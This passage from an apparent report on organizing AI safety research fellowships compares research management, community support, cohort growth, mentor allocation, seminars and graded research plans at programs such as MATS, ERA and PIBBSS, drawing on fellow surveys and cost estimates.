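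One mentor who was short of time said that the research manager, who knew what MATS expected in its written assignments, helped the fellow structure them so the mentor could concentrate on the content. The manager also told the mentor about the fellow's small doubts and signs of dissatisfaction, which the mentor could then raise at the next meeting. The mentor thought these would otherwise have come to light much later or not at all.

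### Compared with the coaching it replaced

Fellows' answers did not clearly improve after MATS replaced Scholar Support with research management:

| Fellows' answers | Scholar Support, summer 2023 | Research management, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending it, average | 7.9/10 | 7.9/10 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 |
| Grant equivalent, median | $750 | $1,000 |
| Grant equivalent, average | $3,705 | $1,711 |
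| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 |
| Productive hours gained, average | 22 | 21 |

The average value fell by more than half from summer to winter, but one fellow raised the summer figure considerably by valuing Scholar Support at $40,000, and confirmed that this was not a typing error. If about 30 people answered, as the figures for productive hours suggest, the summer average without that fellow would be around $2,450. In summer, MATS also asked only fellows who had used the service, whereas the winter average seems to include a few who never met a manager.

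The median fellow gained one productive hour a week in both the eight-week summer program and the ten-week winter program, so the higher median total in winter doesn't show an improvement either.

Scholar Support staff didn't usually meet mentors, although mentors may have benefited indirectly from better-organized fellows. Mentors began to benefit directly in winter, when they received regular information about their fellows. All who answered wanted to keep working with a research manager, although one wanted a different person. An organizer whose mentors already know how their fellows are doing may therefore gain less from switching to this model.

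### What a manager costs

Fellows and mentors together valued research management at $183,810 in winter 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues don't say how many research managers MATS employed for that cohort, so comparing this value with costs requires assuming a number. One option is five, the number of coaches in the previous program.

MATS's *Research Manager*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists a salary of $130,000 to $180,000 a year in Berkeley, or about $25,000 to $35,000 for ten weeks. Five managers would cost $125,000 to $173,000 for ten weeks, more than the fellows' total but slightly less than the combined total. Managers probably earned less at the time. An earlier MATS advertisement in London listed £30 to £45 an hour, or £12,000 to £18,000 for ten 40-hour weeks.

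The comparison looks worse if managers have fewer fellows each. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, uses a rough figure of six fellows per manager. At that ratio, the 63 winter fellows would have needed ten or eleven managers, costing at least $250,000 at current pay. These figures leave out benefits and pay for the months between cohorts, though managers do other useful work during those months.

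Filan reasons that a manager with six fellows adds about as much work as one more fellow would, because fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done. He thinks these estimates are plausibly, but not obviously, accurate. A manager would need seven fellows to add as much work at the winter average of 14%, and ten at the median of 10%.

An extra fellow would cost less than a manager but would also need a mentor. Research management therefore makes the most sense when good mentors are harder to find than money. Filan's measure is closer to what a funder is paying for, since the grant question measures only what the meetings were worth to the people who had them. But both measures rely on people estimating how much a service helped them, usually soon after they used it.

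### Complaints about research management

After the 2024 extension, MATS reported that junior fellows with little experience of being managed were often unsure how to benefit from a research manager's help. MATS considered giving them a clear list of services with examples of typical interactions, and thought managers could be more directive. Some fellows also wanted managers to be more proactive so that nobody would "fall through the cracks".

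Experienced researchers may get more management than they need. One fellow, who worked alone in winter 2023–24, didn't need a manager to stay on track and thought most meetings were a poor use of time, apart from help with the research plan. ERA's managers also found that needs varied widely between fellows and changed during the program. They advised asking each fellow at the start how they wanted to work, then adjusting as the project and the mentor's availability changed.

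Optional coaching lets fellows who don't need help skip meetings, but beginners may not realize that a coach could help them. A reasonable compromise is to make meetings the default and let fellows cut back. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which supports researchers working to reduce the risk of extreme future suffering, has a manager meet each research affiliate about once a week unless the affiliate opts out (*Open Position*).

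Another common complaint is that managers lack research experience. Among the winter 2023–24 mentors who worked with a manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more. Rocket and colleagues said research experience would be a key factor in their next round of hiring. Some ERA fellows also considered the managers too junior.

Some ERA fellows said a manager's knowledge of the subject had profoundly shaped their project, while others had little need for it. Most found technical conversations with their mentor considerably more valuable than those with their manager. Organizers should probably look for managers with research experience if mentors are busy or distant, but can give more weight to skill with people and projects if mentors are attentive. Filan and his colleagues, however, think a manager at MATS needs relevant technical knowledge because being friendly and supportive isn't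 enough.

Other complaints were about fellows' relationships with particular managers. One ERA fellow felt their manager wasn't very invested in the project, and another fellow and their manager had different levels of ambition for the work. Some fellows wanted weekly meetings to be less structured, or wanted more meetings that included the mentor. A joint meeting in the first two weeks would help the fellow, manager and mentor discover such differences.

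### Community managers

Community managers look after fellows' wellbeing and the cohort's social life. At MATS, the community manager helped with conflicts, gave emotional support, and referred fellows to doctors or mental health services. The community manager also organized outings for fellows from underrepresented groups and noticed when people were working too much.

Only a few fellows used community support heavily. In summer 2023, about 15% of fellows accounted for most of the meetings, and in the winter 67% met the community manager just once. Fellows credited the support with 202 extra productive hours in the summer and 170 in the winter, but the median was zero both times. The median fellow reported a 2% improvement in mental health in the summer and a 5% improvement in wellbeing in the winter.

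The median is a poor way to judge a service that most people need only in a crisis. Several fellows who never asked for help said they were glad it was available. Others thought they had benefited from a healthier atmosphere in the cohort, a benefit that is even harder to measure.

Research managers also give emotional support, but a fellow may not want to discuss burnout or a conflict with someone who reports to their mentor. MATS therefore tries to separate community support from evaluation where appropriate. It now has full-time community managers, who also work on systems for collecting feedback, according to MATS's *Community Manager (London)*. ERA has a community health manager too. A program with 30 fellows may not need a full-time person for this role, but it should assign it to someone who has no part in deciding which fellows continue.

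### How many fellows each manager supports

Programs now differ widely in how many fellows they assign to each manager. The last two columns of the table show how many hours a week a manager would spend on fellows at 1.5 hours each, the figure in *About my Job*, and at 4.5 hours each, the most that ERA's managers spent in 2023.

| Position | Fellows per manager | Hours at 1.5 each | Hours at 4.5 each |
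|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, full-time | About 6 | 9 | 27 |
| GovAI, full-time | 10–15 | 15–22.5 | 45–67.5 |
| Part-time, London | 8–14 | 12–21 | 36–63 |
| Three-month contract | 15–20, in five groups | 22.5–30 | 67.5–90 |

The GovAI figure comes from GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, and the part-time one from *Research Manager, AI Governance*. A manager with 15 fellows can hold weekly meetings and read some drafts, but can't give everyone the close attention that some ERA fellows received. GovAI makes supervisors primarily responsible for feedback on the research, so its managers can concentrate on goals, timelines and career plans. The managers also help select fellows and run events, so they can't spend the whole week on individual support.

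A separate 2026 advertisement, *AI Research Managers, Technical, Governance, or Technical AI Governance*, describes a part-time role, apparently at ERA. Each manager oversees five to eight projects and helps match fellows with experts. ERA's *AI Research Managers* adds that a manager may also mentor fellows directly. This makes good use of the manager's expertise, but those fellows no longer have a manager to talk to who isn't also their mentor.

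According to Häberli and colleagues, a manager at Pivotal gives each fellow weekly help with scoping, obstacles and career planning. For its winter 2025 fellowship, Pivotal recruited managers for particular research areas, such as AI governance and technical AI safety. This suits a program where most fellows have different mentors, because a manager can at least get to know the field. At LASR Labs, staff help manage one paper for each team of three or four, so one conversation about progress can cover several people.

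Some programs hire research managers for only one cohort. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract*, by someone who managed six research groups for MARS, recommends this work to researchers because in three months they can see how several mentors and teams operate. It also cites Ryan Kidd, a co-director of MATS, who says the field is short of research managers. Short contracts can bring in people with recent research experience who don't want to leave research permanently.

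However, when these managers leave, the program loses what they have learned. One winter 2023–24 fellow found it very useful that their manager knew how earlier cohorts had experienced MATS. During the 2024 extension, some fellows built on a previous fellow's research without at first knowing about that person. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks, and noted that such introductions are easiest when the same manager has worked on both projects. A program that relies on contract managers should keep at least one permanent manager who knows the earlier projects.

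## Cohort size and growth

The size of a cohort depends on which resource runs out first. Suppose each of the ten mentors in the example program would take four fellows, the organizer has money for 36 places and desks for 34, and five research managers can support six fellows each. The program can take only 30 fellows, because the managers have no time for more. Funding for ten extra places would add no fellows unless the organizer also hired another manager, and even then the office has desks for only four more.

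Funding limited the size of both 2023 MATS cohorts. According to Rocket and colleagues, the amount MATS raised depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. MATS preferred to fund one more fellow right away rather than save the money for a later cohort, because the applicants who just missed a place were generally quite talented. Lowering the stipend made room for about 18 more fellows in the winter cohort.

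Strong applicants can also run out in some fields but not others. In summer 2023, MATS accepted 69 of 461 applicants for its training phase. Rocket and colleagues report that one mentor accepted 31% of their applicants, while another took no fellows because nobody met their standards. A program can therefore turn away good people while a willing mentor has nobody to supervise. Before recruiting more mentors, an organizer should check which streams had to reject people they wanted.

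### How MATS divided its places among mentors

MATS chose its mentors first and asked each for the largest number of fellows they would take. It couldn't afford that many in total, so its executives allotted places by the value of the marginal fellow, meaning how much one more fellow with that mentor would add. They relied on their own judgment and published no scores. The invented scores below illustrate the method for three mentors.

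| Fellow | Mentor A, experienced, takes up to 8 | Mentor B, new, takes up to 2 | Mentor C, experienced, takes only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Second | 9 | 4 | – |
| Third | 8 | – | – |
| Fourth | 7 | – | – |
| Fifth | 5 | – | – |
| Eighth | 2 | – | – |

If the organizer has money for six fellows, they pick the six highest scores. Mentor A gets four fellows, and B and C get one each, for a total value of 49. A seventh fellow would also go to A, because A's fifth fellow adds more than B's second. Rocket and colleagues describe the same pattern. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one gets any, but a new mentor's first fellow could be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

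The method depends on the scores being roughly right. If the organizer instead divided the six places as evenly as the mentors' limits allow, A would get three, B two and C one, for a total of 46. The difference is small enough that a few wrong guesses could erase it.

The scores can also depend on each other. Rocket and colleagues point out that a mentor's value to the program depends on who else is mentoring, because research agendas can overlap or complement each other. If A and C study the same problem, C's fellow may add less once A has four fellows. On a project that needs two people, the second fellow may add more than the first, so assigning places one at a time to the highest score can miss the best division of places.

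This method disadvantages new mentors, who have had little chance to show what they can do. MATS said it concentrated on making the next cohort as good as possible and did little to prepare for later ones. An organizer who expects to need many more mentors in two years might give a few places to untested ones, accepting a somewhat weaker cohort now.

### What another fellow costs a mentor

Among winter 2023–24 mentors, 95% said another fellow would take time from their own projects, and 20% said it would take time from their existing fellows. These percentages match 19 and 4 mentors out of 20. Most mentors would apparently have given up some of their own research rather than time with their existing fellows.

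However, the mentors were asked about one extra fellow, and most of them had fewer at the time than they had requested. If a better-funded program filled every place that mentors offered, more of them would presumably have to take time from one fellow to give it to another. Rocket and colleagues expected this to happen as funding improved, and saw research managers as a way to let each mentor take more fellows.

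If the example program grows from 30 fellows to 40 with the same ten mentors, and each fellow still gets two hours of a mentor's time each week, the average mentor's load rises from six hours to eight. Over 12 weeks, the program uses 240 more mentor hours. If the mentors refuse to go above six hours, each fellow's share falls to an hour and a half. The organizer can avoid both problems by recruiting three or four more mentors, but the new mentors then give up 240 hours of their own research, so the field loses as much senior researchers' time as it would if the original ten worked the extra hours.

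A new mentor increases the number of fellows when a program is short of mentors. When the program is short of money instead, a new mentor improves the choice of projects without adding fellows. One winter mentor at MATS thought that two fewer people would probably have done a fellowship of this kind if the mentor hadn't taken part. But MATS was short of money that winter, so it might well have given the two places to other mentors who wanted more fellows.

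### How MATS grew

MATS's *Summer 2022* describes that year's cohort as the organization's first full-scale program, and *Summer 2026* describes the 2026 cohort as MATS's largest so far.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 3.2 or 2.7 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
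| Summer 2026, as announced | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The winter 2023–24 retrospective reports 20 mentors in its introduction but later lists 23 by name. The summer 2026 figures are the ones MATS announced beforehand. MATS had 527 alumni when it advertised the autumn 2026 cohort and 631 when it advertised the winter 2027 one. The increase of 104 suggests that the summer cohort came close to its planned size, but this is only a rough check because MATS may not add everyone to the count at the same time.

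MATS grew mainly by finding more mentors. Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of fellows doubled to 120, while the number of mentors rose almost sevenfold, from 15 to 100. The number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from four to 1.2. With only 15 mentors, a cohort of 120 would have required each to take eight fellows.

The supply of mentors was larger than the early cohorts might have suggested. MATS worked with 69 mentors in total from late 2021 to late 2024, fewer than it planned for summer 2026 alone. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor and 57 took part. Some of the others would not have been good mentors, but willingness to mentor no longer seems to have been the main limit.

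Even with a ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor, fellows may share mentors, because a project can have more than one. In the "megastream", a large group of mentors from Anthropic, Redwood Research and other organizations, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions. Some projects also have co-mentors, who attend meetings as needed. Some co-mentors are as involved as the primary mentor, while others may only comment occasionally. If all 120 fellows had separate projects with one primary mentor and one co-mentor, the 100 mentors would fill 240 roles, an average of 2.4 each. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that also takes MATS fellows, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time working with or learning from researchers other than their official mentor, so the mentor count may leave out some of the people who help fellows.

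Mentors also differ widely in how many fellows they take. Neel Nanda had 10 of the 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. There were 2.7 fellows per mentor overall, but if the other 22 mentors split the remaining 53 fellows evenly, the average fellow had a mentor with 3.6. Applicants can estimate how much attention they will get by asking how many fellows a particular mentor is taking and how many hours a week the mentor expects to spend with each.

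MATS is also growing by moving from two cohorts a year to three. With 120 fellows per cohort, the annual total would rise from 240 to 360. With 100 mentors per cohort, MATS would have to fill 300 mentor positions a year, so it would need either many more mentors or many willing to work with two or three cohorts.

An organizer could keep each cohort small by running more of them. Three cohorts of 40 take as many fellows in a year as one cohort of 120 but need a third of the desks. A mentor who can supervise only one person at a time could also work with three fellows over the year. The disadvantages are a crowded calendar and three rounds of selection.

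### Small programs

Dovetail had four fellows and one leader. According to *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the leader received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. The fourth fellow had already worked with the leader on an AI Safety Camp project.

A program with one mentor can serve only a narrow range of people. The leader of one such program rejected some applicants for knowing too little mathematics and others for being too advanced to benefit from the leader's help. A program with 50 mentors can often match an applicant with another mentor if the first choice is a poor fit.

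The leader was impressed by the applicants and wished for more funding to accept more of them, but was already struggling to keep up with four projects. More funding would have added fellows without giving any of them more guidance, unless the leader had also brought in a second mentor or put several fellows on one project. Organizers tend to notice a shortage of money first because they see the good applicants they have to reject, while a shortage of mentoring time becomes obvious only after the program starts.

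Small groups can organize themselves with little help from staff. Dovetail's fellows began arranging meetings to read papers and textbooks together without being told to. The leader also set up a chat server and invited a few outside researchers, so the group of five had more people to learn from. They used the server so much that the leader no longer followed every conversation.

PIBBSS, with about 20 fellows, is larger but still small enough for everyone to hear about everyone else's work. Ten-minute talks by 20 fellows take less than three and a half hours. MATS gave its winter 2023–24 fellows ten minutes each and spread the talks over two days so that nobody had to choose between rooms. Ten-minute talks by all 98 fellows in summer 2025 would have taken more than 16 hours. That cohort instead had ten selected talks and a poster session for everyone.

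A small cohort may not become close, as PIBBSS found in 2024. Dovetail's fellows met every week, but they spent most of the meeting on brief updates and couldn't follow each other's projects. The leader later wished the fellows had presented their work to each other a few weeks in, which would have been easy to arrange with only four people.

### Getting to know people in a large cohort

MATS says its alumni report that, years after the program, the connections they made with peers have affected them most. A larger cohort offers more potential connections and is more likely to include someone else working on the same narrow problem, which matters to a fellow whose mentor has no other fellows.

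A larger cohort doesn't give fellows more time to meet each other. In a program of 30, a fellow could have a half-hour conversation with everyone else in 14.5 hours. In a program of 120, this would take 59.5 hours, or about an eighth of a 12-week program. Most fellows will never have a proper conversation with most of the others. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 made five new professional contacts, probably including some people outside the program. Doubling the cohort seems unlikely to have raised the number to ten.

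Fellows in a large program may need help to meet people outside their own stream. One winter fellow appreciated MATS's weekly discussion groups because random assignment helped them meet more of the cohort. MATS's community managers also arrange social events. In a program with 20 fellows, eating lunch together might be enough for fellows to meet most of the people these activities would introduce them to.

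Visits to other organizations, like the lunch at FAR Labs, get harder as a cohort grows, because the host's staff doesn't grow with it. If an office has 15 researchers willing to have lunch with visitors, a group of 60 fellows means four for every researcher. Splitting the fellows into groups of ten leaves more researchers than fellows at each lunch, but the office then has to host six lunches, or twelve for a cohort of 120. At some point the researchers will not want to host more. Organizers of large programs could give priority to fellows who want to work in the host's field and send the others elsewhere.

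### Whether growth weakens a program

Growth lets a program accept people who would otherwise just miss out. The value of this depends on how well organizers can identify the best applicants. Rocket and colleagues believe that a small number of people account for most of the program's impact. If selection were perfect, a program could take only those few and save everyone else's time. Because selection is imperfect, the program will reject some of these high-impact people.

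Suppose ten of MATS's 429 winter applicants would go on to do exceptional work, and seven of them were among the 63 admitted. Doubling the cohort might bring in only two more, but the extra 63 places could still be worth the money if exceptional researchers are valuable enough. MATS has tended to be cautious and has said it would rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admit a weak one.

A common objection to growth is that the field can't employ everyone it trains. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. He found that a major constraint on technical organizations was a lack of senior people to supervise others. Even well-funded organizations could take on only so many junior researchers before supervision got worse, so they hired very selectively. Doubling the number of fellows could therefore leave twice as many people competing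 for the same jobs.

Fellowships can relieve this shortage a little, because they also train mentors. One winter 2023–24 mentor estimated that MATS had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months. They planned to take two or three interns that summer, when they might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two. Some fellows will also become mentors, but that takes years, and a program that doubles its intake now will need jobs for its fellows much sooner.

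Others worry that growth weakens mentorship. MATS has fewer fellows per mentor than it used to, so fellows are not obviously competing harder for attention. But recruiting mentors quickly brings in less experienced ones. The share of mentors who were new to MATS rose from 5 of 15 in summer 2023 to 16 of 23 the following winter, though fellows' average rating of their mentors hardly changed, going from 8.0 to 8.1 out of 10.

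This is moderately reassuring about new mentors. It is weaker evidence about growth, because the two cohorts were almost the same size and MATS still had to find more than 70 additional mentors to reach 100. Most fellows also have no other AI safety mentor to compare theirs with. To detect dilution, an organizer could ask fellows in every cohort how many hours a week they spend with their mentors, then compare the answers for first-time and returning mentors.

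People who know MATS well also disagree about whether the typical fellow has become stronger or weaker as the program has grown, partly because they disagree about what makes a good fellow. Someone who cares most about skill in running machine-learning experiments may see improvement, while someone who wants fellows to think hard about why advanced AI could be dangerous may see decline. A falling acceptance rate wouldn't show that fellows had become stronger, since it could just as easily result from more weak applications as from tougher competition.

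A very large program also influences what the whole field works on. Rocket and colleagues noted that MATS had about 60 fellows when there were only around 500 technical AI safety researchers, so its choice of mentors could steer the field unintentionally. In that cohort, 37% of fellows' talks involved mechanistic interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to favor other subjects in the next cohort. It also planned an advisory board of senior researchers to help choose mentors.

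Having more mentors makes it easier to cover more subjects, and by autumn 2026 MATS had seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy. But one organization chooses all the mentors. If the same number of fellows were spread across several independent programs, a mistake by one selection committee would affect fewer of them, though each program would need to pay for its own staff and selection process.

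## Seminars, workshops and training during the fellowship

A fellow can spend three months on one mentor's question and learn little about the rest of the field. Many fellows also lack some of the skills their project needs. Programs can teach fellows before the project starts, hold seminars and workshops alongside it, or let them learn by doing the research.

Training fellows before the main phase leaves that phase free for research, but fellows may not yet know what their project will require. Teaching during the project can address the problems they are stuck on, but every scheduled hour takes time away from research. Learning by doing requires no scheduled time, but a fellow may spend three days on a problem that someone else could have explained in an hour.

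### What half a day a week costs

Suppose the example program adds seven weekly discussions, each taking half a day including the reading. Each fellow gives up 3.5 of 60 working days, or about 6%. Across 30 fellows, this comes to 840 hours.

The same half day is a larger loss later in the program:

| Working days left | Share of the remaining time |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8% |
| 30 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 5% |
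| 5 | 10% |

General teaching fits better early in a fellowship, when fellows can plan around a lost morning and the material can still influence their choice of research question. In the last week, a seminar may take the only morning left to rerun the main experiment. Workshops on particular tools are more useful once fellows know which tools they need.

### From Alignment 201 to strategy discussions

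Before the main phase in summer 2023, MATS had its fellows take Alignment 201, a course from AI Safety Fundamentals, in four remote sessions with a teaching assistant. About 25% of fellows attended none, and only about 15% attended all four. Rocket and colleagues think attendance was low because many mentors assigned their own reading, and some told fellows to give the course a lower priority.

Fellows gave the course an average rating of 6.8 out of 10 and a net promoter score of −18, meaning detractors outnumbered promoters. One fellow found the group's conversations too basic, while another wanted a slower pace. Several thought much of the value came from their facilitator's experience and insight.

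For winter 2023–24, MATS replaced the Alignment 201 course with seven weekly discussions of AI safety strategy. Rocket and colleagues explain that the course had been designed for remote groups with varied backgrounds, limited time and little facilitation, constraints that didn't necessarily apply to MATS. The change also addressed a weakness in the previous cohort's work. According to MATS, alumni reviewers found those fellows much better at planning their research than at explaining how it would reduce the risk from AI.

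The discussions at MATS covered questions such as how artificial general intelligence might arise, how hard alignment is, and what governance measures would help. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. MATS included all fellows by default but let them opt out.

The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions, though MATS had described the last one, on positive futures, as highly optional. When MATS asked about the number of sessions, 51% of fellows said they would have preferred fewer, and 5.7% wanted many fewer.

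Some fellows found the discussions too basic. This isn't surprising, since MATS had told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew the material in the introductory alignment course. Many wanted stronger facilitation, and one asked for more technical readings that people wouldn't get through without extra motivation. Two others said some of the content would have come up in informal conversations anyway.

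Timing was another problem. One fellow found it much harder to spare roughly half a day for reading and discussion as deadlines approached, and wanted more of the sessions at the start, when they would also have helped people get to know each other. Half a day seems a fair estimate for the heavier weeks. By MATS's own reading times, the required texts took 66 minutes in week one and 128 minutes in week four. Discussion brought the total to between 2 and 3.5 hours, and slow readers would have needed longer.

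Some of the benefits were social. One fellow met more of the cohort through the random groups and appreciated the chance to talk with people who were quiet on subjects other than AI safety.

It's hard to tell how much fellows learned from the discussions. Their ratings of how well they understood the agendas of major alignment organizations rose by an average of 1.93 points out of 10 in winter, compared with 1.75 the previous summer. But the summer fellows first rated themselves after the online course, so the summer figure leaves out anything they learned from it. Fellows in both cohorts also learned from seminars, mentors and each other.

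MATS planned to move more of the sessions to the start of the next program and to have fellows opt in. In summer 2024, it cut the series to five weeks and marked a few core readings for each week. The required reading on governance fell from 67 minutes to 25. Facilitators also received summaries of the readings for some weeks, which may have helped with the complaints about facilitation.

As with optional coaching, the fellows who would benefit most may not opt in. An organizer could make the first two sessions the default for everyone and the rest optional. In the example program, those two sessions would take one working day per fellow instead of 3.5.

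### Guest seminars

MATS also cut its guest seminars from 23 in summer 2023 to 12 the following winter. It had decided that hearing from so many speakers wasn't worth the low average attendance.

Besides taking up fellows' time, seminars added to the flow of announcements. MATS sent so many about seminars, workshops and social events that fellows could miss the important ones. At least once, a sizable fraction of the cohort didn't know about an imminent deadline.

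| MATS cohort | Weeks | Guest seminars | Workshops | Seminars and workshops per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 | 23 | 9 | 4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 | 12 | 5, not counting those on required assignments | 1.7 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 | Not listed separately | Not listed separately | 2–3 |

The winter figure rises to 2.4 a week if it includes the strategy discussions. For autumn 2026, MATS advertised seminars and workshops two or three times a week. MATS's *Program Overview* gave the same frequency for an earlier cohort, so this is probably the program's usual schedule.

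Fellows gave the 12 winter seminars an average rating of 6.8 out of 10, where 1 meant the seminar was not worth attending and 10 meant it had significantly changed the fellow's research interests or priorities. Fellows found the seminar better than expected in a third of the ratings and worse in 23%.

The seminars' average rating of 6.8 is respectable given how demanding the top of the scale was. But both the seminars and the surveys were optional, so the ratings exclude fellows who decided a talk wasn't worth their time. At the end of the program, the median fellow considered seminars, workshops and strategy discussions each a small part of the program's value.

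In summer 2023, fellows rated the 11 in-person seminars 0.9 points higher than the 11 remote ones (one other seminar was hybrid). The difference was statistically significant, but the two formats had different speakers, and researchers who lived near Berkeley may have been better speakers or worked on more popular subjects. Rocket and colleagues would still choose an in-person seminar over a remote one, all else equal.

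Fellows can also teach each other. A couple gave seminars that summer, and their peers rated these well even compared with talks by experienced researchers. Those peers may have been generous to their friends, but fellows also know what the rest of the cohort finds confusing. These talks are easy to arrange and give the speaker practice at explaining their research.

If all 30 fellows in the example program attended 12 one-hour seminars, they would spend a combined 360 hours, or 2.5% of their working time. If each talk drew only the ten people most interested in it, the total would be 120 hours, and the other 20 would lose no working time. Low attendance wastes the organizer's effort and the speaker's time, but it isn't necessarily bad for the fellows.

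### Workshops on tools and habits

The five winter workshops covered preparing for a conference, turning research ideas into concrete projects, explaining how a project could have an impact, managing burnout, and evaluating language models efficiently. MATS held separate sessions on the research plan. Several fellows specifically praised the burnout workshop, including one who took part mostly remotely.

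MATS followed up with fellows who had continued into the 2024 extension and found that workshops on good engineering practice and on Hydra, a tool for configuring experiments, had helped with their later work. A survey at the end of each workshop would have missed this, because fellows don't need a system for keeping track of experiments until they have run many of them.

Fellows in the extension often learned technical skills through trial and error. Most saw this as a natural part of research, but others wanted written resources, technical mentorship or pair programming. They asked for help with storing experimental results, managing software environments within a team, and training language models with reinforcement learning. Only 16 people answered the closing survey, and at least 60% of them worried about whether they were ready for technical jobs.

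A weekly office hour with an experienced engineer might work better than more workshops. Fellows would come only when they were stuck, and those who already knew the tools would lose no time. MATS considered something similar after summer 2023, when it noticed that its coaches and many of its mentors were not helping fellows debug code.

### Neel Nanda's training phase

Neel Nanda has kept a separate training phase for his MATS stream and uses it to choose fellows as well as teach them. The winter 2023–24 round ran online from 20 November to 22 December, and 10 of the 30 trainees advanced.

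For the first three weeks, participants watched Nanda do research live, attended his lectures on interpretability, read papers together and worked on research challenges. They also debated whether the field was useful at all. They spent the last two weeks in pairs on the research sprint, which largely decided who advanced.

The sprint gives a mentor much more information than an application can. Nanda's *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025) asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and no more than 20. The sprint's two full-time weeks provide about 80 hours of work and show how people handle setbacks and work with partners. Five of the eight fellows in his summer 2025 stream had little previous experience with this kind of interpretability, so the process doesn't only reward people who already know the field.

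However, most participants don't advance. For winter 2026, Nanda planned to accept about 32 people into the training and take about eight of them to Berkeley. The other 24 would spend a total of 1,920 hours on the sprint alone. An organizer can justify this only if the training is worthwhile even for people who don't advance.

There is some evidence that the training benefits participants, including those who aren't selected to continue. Nanda reports that the median participant rates it as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. In the summer 2025 round, five people who didn't continue with him found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten people write papers based on their sprints. Jay Bailey, an earlier trainee who wasn't selected, said the training helped him decide whether to pursue interpretability in the long term.

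Another 14 people joined the winter 2023–24 training knowing they couldn't advance. Rocket and colleagues see this as a sign that the training is worthwhile even for those who go no further. But as far as they know, none of the 14 completed the research sprint, although all could have. Their participation shows demand for the lectures and discussions, but it is little evidence of whether people would do the sprint without a chance to advance.

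Nanda warns that some people find the competition very stressful. The training is unstructured, which suits some participants better than others. Most events take place between 5 and 8 p.m. British time, an awkward time for people in Asia. The first three weeks are part-time, but anyone with a job would need to take two weeks off for the sprint.

The mentor also has to find time for the training. Nanda scheduled his winter 2026 main phase from 5 January to 27 March. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) lists the next training phase as 2 February to 6 March, so he planned to train about 32 candidates while supervising his current fellows. Few mentors could do this without a lot of help.

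### Reading groups, retreats and a week of judging projects

PIBBSS had to teach its fellows more than MATS did because it recruited researchers from other fields. Of its 20 fellows in 2022, six had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and ten knew about it but not the technical discussions. PIBBSS gave them a six-week reading group before the fellowship, two retreats, and a talk roughly every two weeks.

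The first retreat, near Oxford, came at the start of the summer. It introduced arguments about AI risk, ways of reasoning about future systems, and some of the mathematics of information and reinforcement learning. The second took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended. Fellows presented their work for feedback and practiced finding the source of scientific disagreements. By then they had results to discuss and still had time to act on criticism.

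PIBBSS thought it had introduced newcomers to AI risk better than expected, but had not taught them enough machine learning. People can learn why a problem matters in a six-week reading group, but they need much longer to learn to run experiments on it. The projects that made good progress on the foundations of aligning current kinds of AI systems tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning. PIBBSS planned to teach more machine learning the next year and to give more weight to previous experience when selecting fellows for such projects.

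During week 0, LASR Labs teaches participants about different research agendas and how each might reduce risk. Participants have to state their project preferences at the end of the week, which gives them an immediate reason to do the reading. One participant credited the staff with introducing key topics and ideas that week. In later weeks, LASR Labs offers reading groups and talks alongside the research.

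### Research with AI coding tools

AI tools are changing which technical skills are worth teaching in a workshop. In 2025, Nanda called language models a crucial research tool, especially for people entering a new field, and strongly recommended that applicants use them. He suggested Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and provided a file of papers, tutorials and source code for applicants to give to a model. Applicants were still responsible for the quality of their code and writing.

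Specific recommendations go out of date quickly, so a short guide that staff revise for each cohort is probably better than a fixed course. Coding agents, which can write and run code with little supervision, also make it easier for a beginner to produce an experiment that runs but tests the wrong thing. In the 2024 extension, fellows already had more trouble with research methods and the details of machine learning than with basic programming. A good workshop might ask fellows to find deliberate errors in an AI-written experiment, such as test data leaking into the training set.

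## Research plans, milestones and final deliverables

Most programs ask fellows to write or present something by set dates. These milestones can help fellows plan their projects, help staff notice when a project is in trouble, and provide evidence for later decisions, such as whether to fund an extension.

These purposes conflict once someone grades the work. Suppose a fellow in the example program hands in a research plan at the end of week six and suspects that the main experiment can't distinguish between two explanations. If only the research manager will read the plan, the fellow has good reason to mention this, because the manager may know someone who can suggest a better experiment. If the grade affects the fellow's chance of an extension, leaving the doubt out is safer, and staff may not hear about it until week ten.

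The best deadline for a research plan also depends on the plan's purpose. A plan helps the fellow most in the first weeks, but reviewers have little to judge that early. A halfway deadline gives them more to judge but leaves the fellow at most six weeks to act on their criticism.

### The MATS research plan

In winter 2023–24, every MATS fellow had to submit a research plan halfway through the main phase. It began with a threat model, an account of how AI could cause serious harm. A theory of change then explained how the research would help prevent that harm. The last part was a project plan based on the SMART principles, which call for goals that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Ten MATS alumni graded the plans, as Rocket and colleagues report:

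| Part of the plan | Maximum points | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model or risk factor | 20 | 15 |
| Theory of change | 40 | 32 |
| Planned activities and outputs | 40 | 32 |
| Whole plan | 100 | 76 |

Fellows could earn 60 of the 100 points by explaining why their project mattered, so a fellow with excellent experiments but no account of the danger could get 40 at most. This weighting fits one of MATS's stated reasons for the assignment, to develop fellows' ability to contribute to research strategy.

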